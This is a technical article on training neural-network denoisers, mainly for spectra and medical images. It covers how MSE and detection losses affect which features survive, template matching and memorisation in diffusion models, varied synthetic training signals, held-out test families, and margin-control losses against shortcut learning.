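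These gains are for mergers like those used in training. Yan and colleagues leave for future work whether such networks can find mergers with elongated orbits, or signals outside the template family altogether. A more flexible boundary lets a network accept unfamiliar signals, but the training labels contain no information about them.

A network can resemble a matched filter without being limited to known signals. Stanković and Mandic (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, show that every convolutional layer works as a bank of matched filters, which slide short patterns along the input. These patterns are typically only three or five points long, which is enough for a single peak or edge, and a denoiser can use such pieces to restore a signal it has never received. The three-peak template, by contrast, spans 61 points and describes the whole signal.

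### What denoising costs a detector

A detector often has to work from denoised data. Denoising cannot help the best possible detector, because that detector could do the denoising itself. At best, a denoiser preserves the information the detector needs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) cite the general form of this fact, the data processing inequality, in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising*.

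In the simplest case, every training signal is either the three-peak pattern or zero, and the ideal MSE output is the pattern multiplied by its probability given the recording. A matched filter applied to this output ranks recordings in the same order as one applied to the raw data, so the ideal denoiser preserves the information needed to detect the pattern. But this denoiser is also a template matcher, because it can only output scaled copies of the pattern, which is zero at position 65. With such a narrow set of training signals, training with MSE discards the same information as training with a detection loss.

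Li and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the background varies. They simulated nuclear medicine images with backgrounds of randomly placed lumps, and added a faint blob of known shape and position to half of them. They then trained convolutional denoisers of 3 to 13 layers on 20,000 images and measured how well several detectors could find the blob before and after denoising. The root mean squared error fell from 75.4 in the noisy images to 13.1 with the 3-layer denoiser and 11.5 with the 13-layer one. But as the denoisers got deeper, the strongest detectors became worse at finding the blob. Denoisers trained with a perceptual loss, which compares features extracted by another network instead of pixels, showed the same pattern.

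As the denoiser became deeper, detection fell faster for narrow blobs than for wide ones, and it did not fall significantly for the widest. Li and colleagues attribute this to MSE, because a large blob contributes more to it than a small one.

They also tested purely linear denoisers, in which they could follow the information from layer to layer. A linear detector had an AUC of 0.638 on the noisy images. With a 15-layer denoiser, the AUC stayed at 0.638 until the last layer, which merges 32 internal images into one and lowered the AUC to 0.616. This drop is small but real, since the standard error was 0.003.

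The linear case suggests why a denoiser weakens some information more than the rest. Any set of signals can be split into uncorrelated components, each with its own variance $v$. The linear estimate with the lowest MSE multiplies each noisy component by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A component with nine times the noise variance keeps 90% of its size, while one with a ninth of the noise variance keeps 10%. This shrinking can in principle be reversed. However, the linear detector in this experiment did not use components that were very weak compared with the strongest one, and Li and colleagues found that fewer components passed its cut-off as the denoiser grew deeper. Some of the information that seems lost may therefore still be in the image, but too faint for this detector to use.

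Denoising can still help a weak detector. A shallow detection network found the blob more reliably after a three-layer denoiser had processed the images, because the denoiser performed processing that the detector could not. The benefit disappeared when either network was deeper.

### Adding a detection loss

To protect a feature that a detector needs, an engineer can add the detector's error to the denoiser's loss:

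$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{MSE}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{task}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $L_{\text{task}}$ may be cross-entropy. The detector takes the denoised signal $\hat{x}$ as input, so backpropagation through the detector can compute how each point of $\hat{x}$ should change.

Suppose the detector has one layer and outputs the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot\hat{x}+b)})$, where $w$ is its list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If the label $c$ is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the denoised signal is $(p-c)\,w$. The task loss can therefore push the denoised signal only along $w$. At positions where $w$ is zero, as it should be at position 65, only the MSE affects the denoised signal, and the MSE's coefficient in the loss has fallen to $1-\lambda$.

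Li, Li and Anastasio (2022), in *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising*, applied this method to simulated low-dose CT scans of lungs, half of which contained a realistic nodule. They first trained a convolutional denoiser with MSE alone. Then they attached a one-layer detector and trained it together with the last few layers of the denoiser, keeping the earlier layers fixed. The same team's later study, Li, Li and Anastasio (2024), *Investigating the use of signal detection information in supervised learning-based image denoising*, gives these AUC values for finding a nodule at a random position, measured on 20,000 test images:

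| Layers in the denoiser | MSE only | With the detection loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.575 | 0.698 |
| 11 | 0.571 | 0.715 |
| 13 | 0.553 | 0.707 |
| 15 | 0.550 | 0.713 |

After training with MSE alone, the detector did little better than guessing. The added loss improved it at every depth, and retraining the last one or two layers gave most of the benefit.

How much the images degraded depended on the task weight. In the 2022 experiments, with the last three layers trainable, the root mean squared error rose from 1.344 to 1.361 at a weight of 0.7, a change the team judged insignificant. At 0.99 it reached 2.113, an increase of more than 50%. The images also became blurrier as the weight increased, so a setting that helps a detector may make the image worse for a human reader.

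Part of the gain may come from rearranging information instead of preserving it. A one-layer detector can only add up weighted pixel values, which makes a nodule at an unknown position hard to find. The denoiser has several nonlinear layers, so under a task loss it can do some of the detecting itself and change the image into a form that the one-layer detector can use. For nodules at a fixed position, Li and colleagues (2024) found that detectors not used in training also did better, so the change was not useful to only one detector. Separating the two explanations would require applying a near-ideal detector, like the strongest one in the 2021 study, to both the raw and the denoised scans.

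### When the task changes

Retraining a detector for a new task cannot recover what the denoiser has removed. The 2022 study tested this by training denoisers on nodules at one fixed position and evaluating them on nodules at random positions, and vice versa. The 2024 study added tasks in which the detector had to identify which of several positions held the nodule. In each case the team trained a new detector for the new task, so any remaining drop in performance came from the denoised images.

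A denoiser used on a new task always performed worse than one trained for that task. The gap was much larger when the original training task was the simpler of the two. A denoiser trained on nodules at random positions still worked fairly well when the position was fixed, but one trained on a fixed position did not work well on random positions. When Li and colleagues (2024) let the nodule appear within a circle around its training position, the gap widened with the circle's radius. Lowering the weight of the task loss narrowed the gap until it was insignificant.

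The slope $(p-c)\,w$ may explain this. If the nodule is always in the centre, the useful detector weights are concentrated there, so the task loss does not penalize the denoiser for removing a nodule elsewhere. Training with nodules at random positions spreads the penalty over the image. These changes in task were mild, since the object was still a lung nodule. The comparison was also with denoisers trained for the new task, so it does not show whether a mismatched task loss is worse than none.

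### When an added loss makes things worse

Denoising can also harm later decisions based on data other than medical scans. In *How Much Capacity Does EEG Denoising Need?*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) trained denoisers to remove contamination caused by eye and muscle movements from electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained with a loss close to L1, then used the denoised recordings to classify which movement each of nine people was imagining.

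Denoising made a classifier based on common spatial patterns (CSP) less accurate. These patterns are weighted combinations of electrodes whose power differs between the imagined movements. On recordings with added eye-movement contamination, accuracy fell from 61.2% to at most 54.7% after denoising. Bindra and Panwar had trained the classifier from scratch on denoised data, so a mismatch between training and test data did not cause the drop. On natural recordings without added contamination, accuracy fell from 64.3% to at most 59.7%. Four neural-network classifiers showed smaller or inconsistent changes, none significant after correction for multiple comparisons, perhaps because they could adapt to the altered signals.

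The denoisers may have removed too much of the signal. In quiet stretches with little visible contamination, all but the smallest denoiser removed 35% to 59% of the recording's amplitude. They also processed each electrode separately, which could disturb the relations between electrodes that CSP uses. A larger denoiser that processed all 22 electrodes together reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

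Bindra and Panwar then added a loss meant to help the classifier by preserving the CSP features, but it reduced accuracy further. Compared with no denoising, accuracy fell by 0.043 with the reconstruction loss alone, by 0.061 with the added loss at a weight of 0.1, and by 0.102 at a weight of 1.0.

This result is consistent with the lung study because the two studies added different losses. In the lung study, the loss was the detector's error, and the detector kept learning as the denoiser changed. In the EEG pilot, the loss compared a fixed set of features and did not measure classification errors, so a denoiser could achieve a low loss without keeping the movements distinguishable. Bindra and Panwar suggest training the denoiser and classifier together, which is close to what the lung study did. Their pilot is therefore evidence against using this feature loss as a substitute for classification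 error, and a reason to measure accuracy after adding any task loss.

### Low variance does not mean low value

Reconstruction may neglect useful features even when a recording contains no noise. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split photographs from TinyImagenet, a standard classification data set, into components ordered by how much of the pixel variance each explains. They then trained classifiers on images that contained only some of the components. Classifiers reached 45% accuracy using the highest-variance components, which together explain 90% of the variance, and 55% using the lowest-variance components, which explain only 20%. The two sets overlap, but the second was more useful for classification even though it matters far less for squared error.

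This finding makes the drops in detection performance less surprising, because a denoiser trained with MSE shrinks low-variance components most. But the finding depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification relied on much the same components in data sets without backgrounds. The spectra in the four-peak example are closer to those data sets if the decision concerns their tall peaks.

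Their second experiment is more encouraging for combined losses. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list. Also training a classifier on the list greatly improved classification accuracy without affecting the reconstruction error. At one level of reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. Networks that reconstruct equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much useful information they make available.

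A task loss can conflict with reconstruction more easily in a denoiser than in these autoencoders. The autoencoders' classifier took an internal representation as input, and a large enough network has room there for features that reconstruction hardly needs. In the lung study, the detector's input was the denoised image itself, so any change that helped detection could move the image away from the clean target. An engineer who needs both outputs can attach the detector to an internal layer, as in the autoencoders, but the task loss then does not ensure that the feature survives in the denoised signal.

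### Choosing the loss

A network trained with a detection loss discards any part of the signal that does not help to separate the classes, however large that part is. MSE gives every point a target, but a network with limited capacity can still lose small, weak or rare features, even if a decision depends on them. In deeper networks, training with cross-entropy can also favour some useful features over others, depending on the path gradient descent takes to its solution.

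If the user needs only a decision, training a detector on the raw recordings is usually better, since a sufficiently capable detector gains nothing from denoising. A combined loss is justified when a person or a fixed detector must work from the denoised signal and MSE alone has damaged a known feature. The training task should then cover at least the positions, sizes and shapes expected in use, and the engineer should compare accuracy on the denoised signals with accuracy on the raw ones. No weight is safe in general. A weight of 0.7 did little damage to the lung images, while 0.1 already hurt the EEG classifier, but the two weights are not comparable because the effect of each depends on the scale of the losses it combines.

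The task must also depend on the feature that needs protection. In the four-peak example with noise of 0.5, deleting the familiar peak of height 0.3 lowers the AUC for detecting the whole pattern only from 0.956 to 0.950. A loss for detecting the whole pattern would therefore do little to preserve that peak, but a loss for detecting the peak by itself would preserve it. Neither loss would protect the peak at position 65, because an engineer can write a detection loss only for a feature that someone expects.

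## Choosing training signals so that matching does not suffice

A reconstruction loss compares every point of the output with the clean signal, so it doesn't require a list of expected features. But it makes this comparison only on the training signals, and if those are too alike, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss is a template matcher.

### The ideal denoiser for a finite set of signals

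Suppose every clean training signal is one of $N$ equally common templates $t_1,\dots,t_N$, and the noise is white and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the templates are then possible, so by Bayes' rule the ideal MSE output, the mean of the possible clean signals, is

$$F(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(y)\,t_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-|y-t_i|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-|y-t_j|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

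Templates closer to the recording get larger weights. Expanding $|y-t_i|^2$ gives $|y|^2-2\,t_i\cdot y+|t_i|^2$, and the factor containing $|y|^2$ cancels because it appears in every term. The recording therefore affects the output only through the matched-filter sums $t_i\cdot y$.

The output is always a weighted average of templates, so it is zero wherever every template is zero, however tall the recorded peak. No other denoiser has a lower MSE on these training signals, so a bigger network or longer training won't necessarily remove the fault.

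Take the three-peak pattern $s$ again, and let half the training signals be $s$ and half be zero. The formula becomes

$$F(y)=\frac{s}{1+\exp\!\big(-(s\cdot y-|s|^2/2)/\sigma^2\big)},$$

which is the pattern multiplied by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as the matched-filter sum grows. The sigmoid equals the probability of the pattern given the recording, which at $\sigma=0.5$ was 0.95 for the four-peak signal without noise. The output therefore contains the three familiar peaks at 95% of their height and nothing at position 65.

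At this noise level, training penalises keeping the fourth peak. Its height of 0.5 is only one standard deviation of the noise, so noise produces similar values at position 65 throughout training, and the target there is always zero.

If the loss and the noise stay the same but every point of the clean training signal is an independent Gaussian value with mean zero and variance 0.25, the ideal MSE output multiplies each recorded value by $0.25/(0.25+\sigma^2)=0.5$. It therefore halves every peak, including the unfamiliar one.

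| Training signals | Peak of 1.0 at 20 | Peak of 0.6 at 50 | Peak of 0.5 at 65 | Peak of 0.3 at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern $s$ or zero | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Independent Gaussian points | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) prove a formula for the ideal denoiser for any mixture of Gaussian clusters. The formula covers both rows because a template is a cluster with no spread.

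The Gaussian restorer denoises poorly because it also leaves half the noise at all 100 points. Its average MSE on the four-peak signal is 0.067, while the template denoiser's is at most 0.017, the MSE of an all-zero output. MSE therefore favours the template denoiser even on a signal where it deletes the unfamiliar peak. But that peak's gain, its height in the output divided by its height in the clean input, is 0 for the template denoiser and 0.5 for the Gaussian restorer.

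### Shape networks that did no better than lookup

Matching can also perform best on real benchmarks. A network that estimates an object's three-dimensional shape from one picture could work out the shape from shading, texture and perspective, or it could recognise the object and output a similar shape from its training data. *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues, 2019) compared three leading networks of this kind (AtlasNet, OGN and Matryoshka Networks) with two methods that can only recognise objects.

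Their clustering method sorts the training shapes into 500 groups, computes an average shape for each group, and trains a classifier to choose a group from the picture. Their retrieval method trains a network to find the most suitable training shape, which it returns unchanged. For reference, they also scored an oracle that is given the true shape and picks the closest training shape.

The shapes came from ShapeNet, a collection of computer models in 55 classes, and the team split each class at random. The score was intersection over union (IoU), the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they fill together. Retrieval had a higher mean and median IoU than all three networks and did best in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN. For one motorcycle, the networks scored 0.38, 0.46 and 0.47, clustering 0.46 and retrieval 0.57, while the closest training shape would have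 scored 0.76. In the vast majority of classes, the networks' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the recognition methods.

Similar scores do not prove that the networks looked shapes up, since different methods can make errors of the same size. They do mean that a good score on this benchmark was no evidence of reconstruction. Tatarchenko and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly recognised objects, and they trace this to the data and the evaluation:

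- **Near twins.** For a typical test shape, the training set contains a very similar one. The oracle beat every other method, so lookup alone could in principle have explained the test data.
- **Aligned objects.** All the shapes in a class face the same way, which makes it easy to learn a typical chair without working out the viewpoint. When the team instead oriented each shape as the camera saw it, OGN and Matryoshka Networks lost a little accuracy and retrieval lost more.
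- **A lenient score.** The interior of a solid object dominates IoU, although its surface carries all the information about its shape. Even at 0.59 a shape can be visibly wrong, and half of the retrieval method's results were below 0.43.

The team recommends a stricter score, the F-score, which combines the share of the output surface that lies close to the true surface with the share of the true surface that the output covers. With this score and camera-oriented shapes, retrieval no longer clearly won. On chairs, Matryoshka Networks scored 0.27, retrieval scored 0.20, and even the oracle, which chooses by IoU, scored only 0.23. The network was evidently doing more than lookup on chairs, which the original benchmark could not show.

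Spectra can have the same problems. When a dataset contains repeated spectra of one substance, a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Tall peaks dominate MSE much as interiors dominate IoU, and peaks that always sit at the same positions make a typical spectrum as easy to learn as a typical chair. The retrieval baseline, which returns the training spectrum that best matches each test recording, takes only a few lines of code. If the denoiser does not beat this baseline, its test error is not evidence that it restores the signal.

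### From copying to generalising

Every real training set is finite, so the template formula always applies, with the training signals as the templates. A network that fully minimised the MSE would turn every recording into a blend of its training signals. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) draws the same conclusion for an arbitrarily large model optimised as well as possible. Trained networks usually stop short of this, and researchers have measured when this happens.

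Most of the measurements come from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and applying a denoiser repeatedly at decreasing noise levels. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and another on 50,000. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this measure, 92.2% of the first model's images were copies, and none of the second model's were.

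As the training set grows, a network can shift abruptly from copying training examples to generating new ones. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, Pan and Kern (2026) trained networks on simulated maps of hydrogen gas in the universe. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 maps, the share of generated maps that were not near-copies rose from 34% to 100% for a medium-sized network and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. Repetition may explain part of the rise, because every network trained for the same number of steps and so went through the smaller sets more often. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also found, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches, that larger networks need more data to stop copying.

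Buchanan and colleagues suggest that size matters because a denoiser with room for fewer templates than there are training signals makes large errors on the signals it cannot store. Copying gives a lower training loss than the correct rule only when these errors add less to the loss than the correct rule's ordinary errors do. In their experiments with synthetic data, the denoiser was a mixture with an adjustable number of clusters, and copying became dominant when that number reached about four fifths of the number of training signals. Ordinary networks do not store signals in countable slots, so this ratio does not apply to them directly.

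Whether a network copies its training images also depends on how long it trains. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, varied the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and the network from 3 million to 201 million parameters. They took copying to begin when the test loss started to diverge from the training loss. The number of training steps before this point grew in proportion to the size of the training set, and larger networks started copying sooner. According to them, large practical models rarely copy because their training ends long before copying would begin.

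These studies mostly judge generated images, but Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, compared a network's denoising error on training images with its error on validation images, which were not used in training. The gap widened with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets. Eventually the validation error rose while the training error was still falling. Anyone training a denoiser can plot both errors over the course of training, ideally for each noise level separately, because the gap was largest at intermediate noise.

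Dodson and colleagues also found copying concentrated at intermediate noise levels. The noise in their experiments had standard deviations from 0.002 to 80. When the network trained on 1,000 images denoised test images in a single step, the share of outputs that were near-copies of a training image peaked at 26%, at noise levels between about 1 and 5. At very low noise the network almost never copied, whereas the ideal template average almost always does. The team also generated images with this network, replacing it with the one trained on 50,000 images only at noise levels from 0.14 to 8.4. This reduced the share of copies among the generated images from 92.2% to zero. The reverse swap raised it from zero to 92.2%.

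At high noise, only coarse features survive, so both networks behave alike. At low noise, the noisy versions of a training image stay so close to the original that training hardly constrains what the network does with other images. A simple model from Kaiser and Kollmann gives a similar pattern. They represent a network's imperfection by blurring every template with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\delta$. The ideal denoiser for the blurred templates is

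$$F_\delta(y)=\frac{\delta^2\,y+\sigma^2\,F(y)}{\delta^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $F$ is the template average computed for a noise variance of $\sigma^2+\delta^2$. The first term passes part of the recording straight through. In the four-peak example with $\delta=0.1$, 92% of the unfamiliar peak survives when $\sigma=0.03$, but only 4% survives when $\sigma=0.5$. The same slightly blurred matcher would thus look like a restorer in a test with little noise.

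### What a copy means for restoration

An image generator fails when it copies a training image, because its purpose is to produce new images. A denoiser, however, should return whatever signal was recorded, so returning an exact copy of a training signal is wrong only when the recording contained a different one.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, studied a case between generation and restoration, in which networks generate a detailed image to fit a degraded one, such as a 32-by-32-pixel face from an 8-by-8 version. The network reproduced the training image when given a degraded training face, but when given a new degraded face it produced new faces that fitted the input and were nearly identical to each other. A network that copies on training inputs therefore does not necessarily copy on new ones. The lack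 of variety is a defect in a generator, which should cover all the plausible faces, but it does not harm a denoiser that has to return one best estimate.

A network can also fail to restore the signal without copying its training maps. In Pan and Kern's experiments, a network trained on 1,024 maps to match given cosmological parameters did not produce copies, but its maps lacked about a third of the large-scale variation. Networks trained on only 64 maps produced nearly correct summary statistics, but their maps were almost exact copies of training maps. Only a comparison with the true clean signal reveals both kinds of failure.

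Another check is to train two networks on separate training sets and compare their outputs. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) did this with photographs of faces. With 1 or 10 training images each, the two networks turned the same very noisy input into different pictures, but with 10,000 to 100,000 they produced much the same face. With that many images, the result no longer depended on which faces each network had trained on, though it may still have depended on both having trained only on faces.

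That dependence matters for unfamiliar signals. In all these studies, generalising means handling new examples from the same source. Suppose 100,000 training spectra all have peaks at positions 20, 50 and 80, with varying heights. A network trained on them could restore new heights accurately without copying any example, but the ideal output at position 65 would still be zero. Adding more signals of the same kind reduces copying but does not help the network restore a new kind of peak.

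### Narrow training sets in spectroscopy

Some published denoisers have been trained on very few distinct signals. *Self-Supervised Noise2Noise-Enhanced Denoising for Continuous-Scan Air-Plasma THz Spectroscopy* (Umra, Alsoloh and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to denoise terahertz pulses using two sets of 200 repeated recordings, and tested them on a third set of 100. One network learned to turn each recording into the average of its set, so it had only two target shapes. A Noise2Noise network used other single recordings from the same two sets as targets, so its targets had the same two underlying waveforms.

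On the third set, the root mean squared error fell from 0.293 for a single raw recording to 0.137 with the first network, 0.132 with the Noise2Noise network and 0.126 with the average of their outputs. A Wiener filter, a classical linear denoiser, reached 0.164. One recording denoised by both networks was as accurate as an average of about five raw ones. From about ten recordings onward, simple averaging did as well or better, because averaging more recordings keeps reducing the noise, while the networks' systematic errors remain.

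A function that only blended the two stored waveforms might also have scored well if the third waveform resembled them. Umra and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a new acquisition but not a fundamentally different sample or waveform, and that accuracy may drop on unfamiliar shapes. Reporting the error from using the closer stored waveform as the output would show how much of the improvement requires more than matching.

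Juhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Detection of Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid Using Surface-Enhanced Raman Spectroscopy and Deep Learning*, trained a network to extract the spectrum of the pollutant PFOS from noisy recordings that also contain a background signal. The training loss was absolute error, and every target was a multiple of one spectrum measured on PFOS powder, so the network needs the recording only to determine the spectrum's height. Its outputs had an average cross-correlation of 0.96 with the targets, but a function that ignored the recording and always returned the powder spectrum would match the shape of every target perfectly.

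This design suits a laboratory that wants to know how much PFOS is in a sample, but its output cannot reveal other pollutants. All the training recordings contained PFOS, so the loss never penalised the network for outputting a PFOS spectrum when given clean water. Including examples without PFOS would add that penalty.

### Random peaks and measured noise

The remedy is to vary whatever the network might otherwise memorise. In the four-peak example with $\sigma=0.03$, different kinds of variation fix different errors. If the peaks at 20, 50 and 80 are present or absent independently of each other, the ideal denoiser has to check each position separately, so it no longer adds a missing peak because the other two are there. It still removes the peak at 65 unless the training signals also include peaks at other positions.

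Suppose instead that every point has a 3% chance of holding a peak, with a height drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ideal output at each point then depends only on the value recorded there, and the same rule applies at every position. At $\sigma=0.03$, this denoiser recovers the heights of all four peaks to within 3%.

Such variety makes the denoiser less sensitive when the noise is strong. At $\sigma=0.5$, the same denoiser turns a recorded value of 1.0 into 0.08 and a value of 0.5 into 0.02, because most such values are more likely to be noise than a rare peak. The two-template denoiser returned the tallest peak at 0.95, since it could combine the evidence from three known positions and the pattern was present half the time. Real peaks span several points, which gives a denoiser more evidence for each one, but the trade-off remains. The training signals should be varied enough to include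 what the user hopes to discover, and variation beyond that reduces sensitivity.

He, Cao and colleagues (2024) combined random signals with real noise in *Noise learning of instruments for high-contrast, high-resolution and fast hyperspectral microscopy*. They recorded 12,500 spectra of a flat gold film, which has no visible Raman peaks, and removed the smooth background to leave the instrument's noise. At each training step, a program generated new clean spectra with 1 to 10 peaks at random positions and widths between 5 and 200 cm⁻¹. They added the measured noise to these spectra to make the training inputs, so the network never trained on a real sample.

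For comparison, the team trained a conventional network on 12,500 pairs of noisy and clean spectra from one sample, a silicon chip with chromium stripes. Both networks worked well on that chip. On graphene, the conventional network smoothed the spectra too much and added artefacts, and its image hardly distinguished a four-layer region from the surface beneath. It also added artefacts on human cells. For both graphene and cells, the output of the network trained on random spectra agreed well with local averages of the recordings.

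The two networks also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training signals. One difference, however, cannot explain the result by itself. He and colleagues' network estimates the noise, which a program then subtracts from the recording. Under MSE, the ideal noise estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[n\mid y]=y-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y],$$

so subtracting it gives the same ideal output as estimating the signal directly. If the network had trained only on the three-peak pattern and blank signals, its ideal noise estimate would include the whole peak at 65.

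Other groups generate their training spectra in similar ways. *Convolution Network with Custom Loss Function* describes a Raman denoiser trained on spectra with random numbers of peaks at random positions, heights and widths. These spectra range from isolated peaks, as in simple chemicals, to the dense overlaps typical of biological samples. Young and colleagues built their synthetic spectra to imitate several measurement techniques, and report that their system detected more peaks in a spectrum than any training example contained.

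Synthetic spectra can still be too simple. *RSPSSL* argues that simulated peaks, noise and baselines lack features that real instruments and samples produce, which makes the denoised spectra less faithful. *SlitNET*, which describes a network for sharpening Raman peaks, lists asymmetric peaks and uneven baselines among the differences between real and synthetic spectra. Its network still gave reasonable results on polystyrene before any training on real data. Using measured noise removes one source of mismatch, and mixing in real spectra from many substances can reduce the rest. Repeating a few real spectra many times would again teach the network to match templates.

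### Holding out whole families

The engineer should keep some families of signals out of training, because a random split of generated spectra only tests the network within the generator's range. With measured data, this means splitting by substance instead of by recording, so that no substance appears in both the training and test sets. For generated data, the engineer could train on spectra with up to six peaks and test on spectra with ten.

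The held-out family has to differ from the training signals in a way that the network could have exploited. For a convolutional denoiser, holding out one stretch of the spectrum may test very little, while new peak widths or new distances between peaks are harder. Holding out one solvent is also a weak test if its peaks coincide with those of the solvents in the training set.

An engineer can use the oracle from the shape study to check the split before training. For each test signal, the engineer finds the closest clean training signal and computes the MSE between the two. If that error is as low as a good denoiser would be expected to reach, a network that only matches known patterns could pass the test, and the test signals need to come from a family more distant from the training signals.

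## Which solution gradient descent finds when several fit

Varied training signals rule out some shortcuts, but many networks may still fit them equally well. Training ends at only one of these networks, and the loss helps determine which, because it affects the path gradient descent takes as well as the best possible solution. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which can often reach almost zero loss either by using the intended feature or by using a shortcut and memorising the exceptions.

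### A perfect feature that loses to a shortcut

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a task that can be solved without a shortcut. Each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and 300 input values. One value, the stable feature, always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, is 10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 values are random noise with standard deviation 1. In a spectrum, the stable feature could be a weak peak that a contaminant always produces, and the shortcut could be a tall peak from a solvent that usually accompanies it.

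Puli and colleagues used cross-entropy to train a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 1,000 examples and tested it on examples in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the stable feature would have made no mistakes. The trained classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, worse than guessing. The training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so gradient descent had almost fully minimized it.

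If a classifier outputs $f(x)$ for an example with label $y$, which is $1$ or $-1$, its margin is $m=y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is right. For two classes, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss again. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their proportions settle. Earlier work that Puli and colleagues cite proved that these proportions approach those of the widest-margin solution. Of all the weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this solution has the smallest sum of squares.

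A small case with ten examples shows why this favours the shortcut. We multiply each example by its label, so that every output should be positive. The stable feature is 1 in all ten, and the shortcut is 10 in nine of them and −10 in the exception. The 298 noise values of an example form a vector of length about 17, and the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. We can therefore use one number for each example's noise along the direction of the exception's noise vector. This number is 17 for the exception, and we set it to 1 for one ordinary example and 0 for the other eight.

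| Classifier | Weight on shortcut | Weight on stable feature | Weight on noise | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Widest margin | 0.098 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.023 |

Both classifiers give every example a margin of at least 1, but the second has about a fortieth of the sum of squared weights. The shortcut is ten times as large as the stable feature, so it needs only a tenth of the weight. The exception's noise is larger still, so a small weight on it corrects the exception. A new exception has different noise, so this weight doesn't correct it, and its output is about $0.023-0.98=-0.95$, which is the wrong class.

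Puli and colleagues proved a general version of this. The widest-margin classifier very probably depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if exceptions to the shortcut make up less than a tenth of the examples, the input has enough dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, so it does not require excess parameters.

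The proof does not give values for its constants, and the widest margin may not fully explain the experiment. If every exception in the small case had its own perpendicular noise vector, the stable feature would overtake the shortcut at about 72 exceptions, but the experiment had about 100. How fast each feature's weight grows probably matters too. At the first step, the shortcut's weight grows eight times as fast as the stable feature's. Because the shortcut is also ten times as large, its contribution to the output grows 80 times as fast. Gradient descent then approaches the widest margin very slowly.

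### Losses that limit the margin

A classifier that uses only the stable feature has the same margin on every example. Puli and colleagues proved the converse for their task. If there are more examples than weights, any linear classifier with equal margins on all the training examples uses only the stable feature. In the small case, the ordinary examples have equal margins only if the weight on the noise is zero. The exception then has the same margin as the others only if the weight on the shortcut is also zero.

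They therefore tested four losses that rise again once the margin is large enough, an approach they call margin control:

- **Squared penalty.** This adds $\lambda f(x)^2$ to the cross-entropy. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18. Other researchers had already proposed this penalty under the name spectral decoupling.
- **Logarithmic penalty.** This adds $\lambda\log(1+f(x)^2)$, which grows more slowly for large outputs.
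- **Mirrored loss.** Beyond a chosen margin, the cross-entropy curve is reflected, so overshooting costs as much as falling short.
- **Damped loss.** This replaces $m$ in the cross-entropy with $m/(1+e^{m/T})$, which rises until $m\approx1.28\,T$ and then falls.

Puli and colleagues compared these losses with plain cross-entropy on three benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut for the type of bird; in CelebA, gender is a shortcut for blond hair; and in CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as waterbirds photographed on land. For the first two columns of results, the team chose the training settings using validation data with group labels. For the last two, it had no group labels, as when an engineer does not know what the shortcut is.

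| Data set | Cross-entropy, groups labelled | Margin control, groups labelled | Cross-entropy, no group labels | Margin control, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

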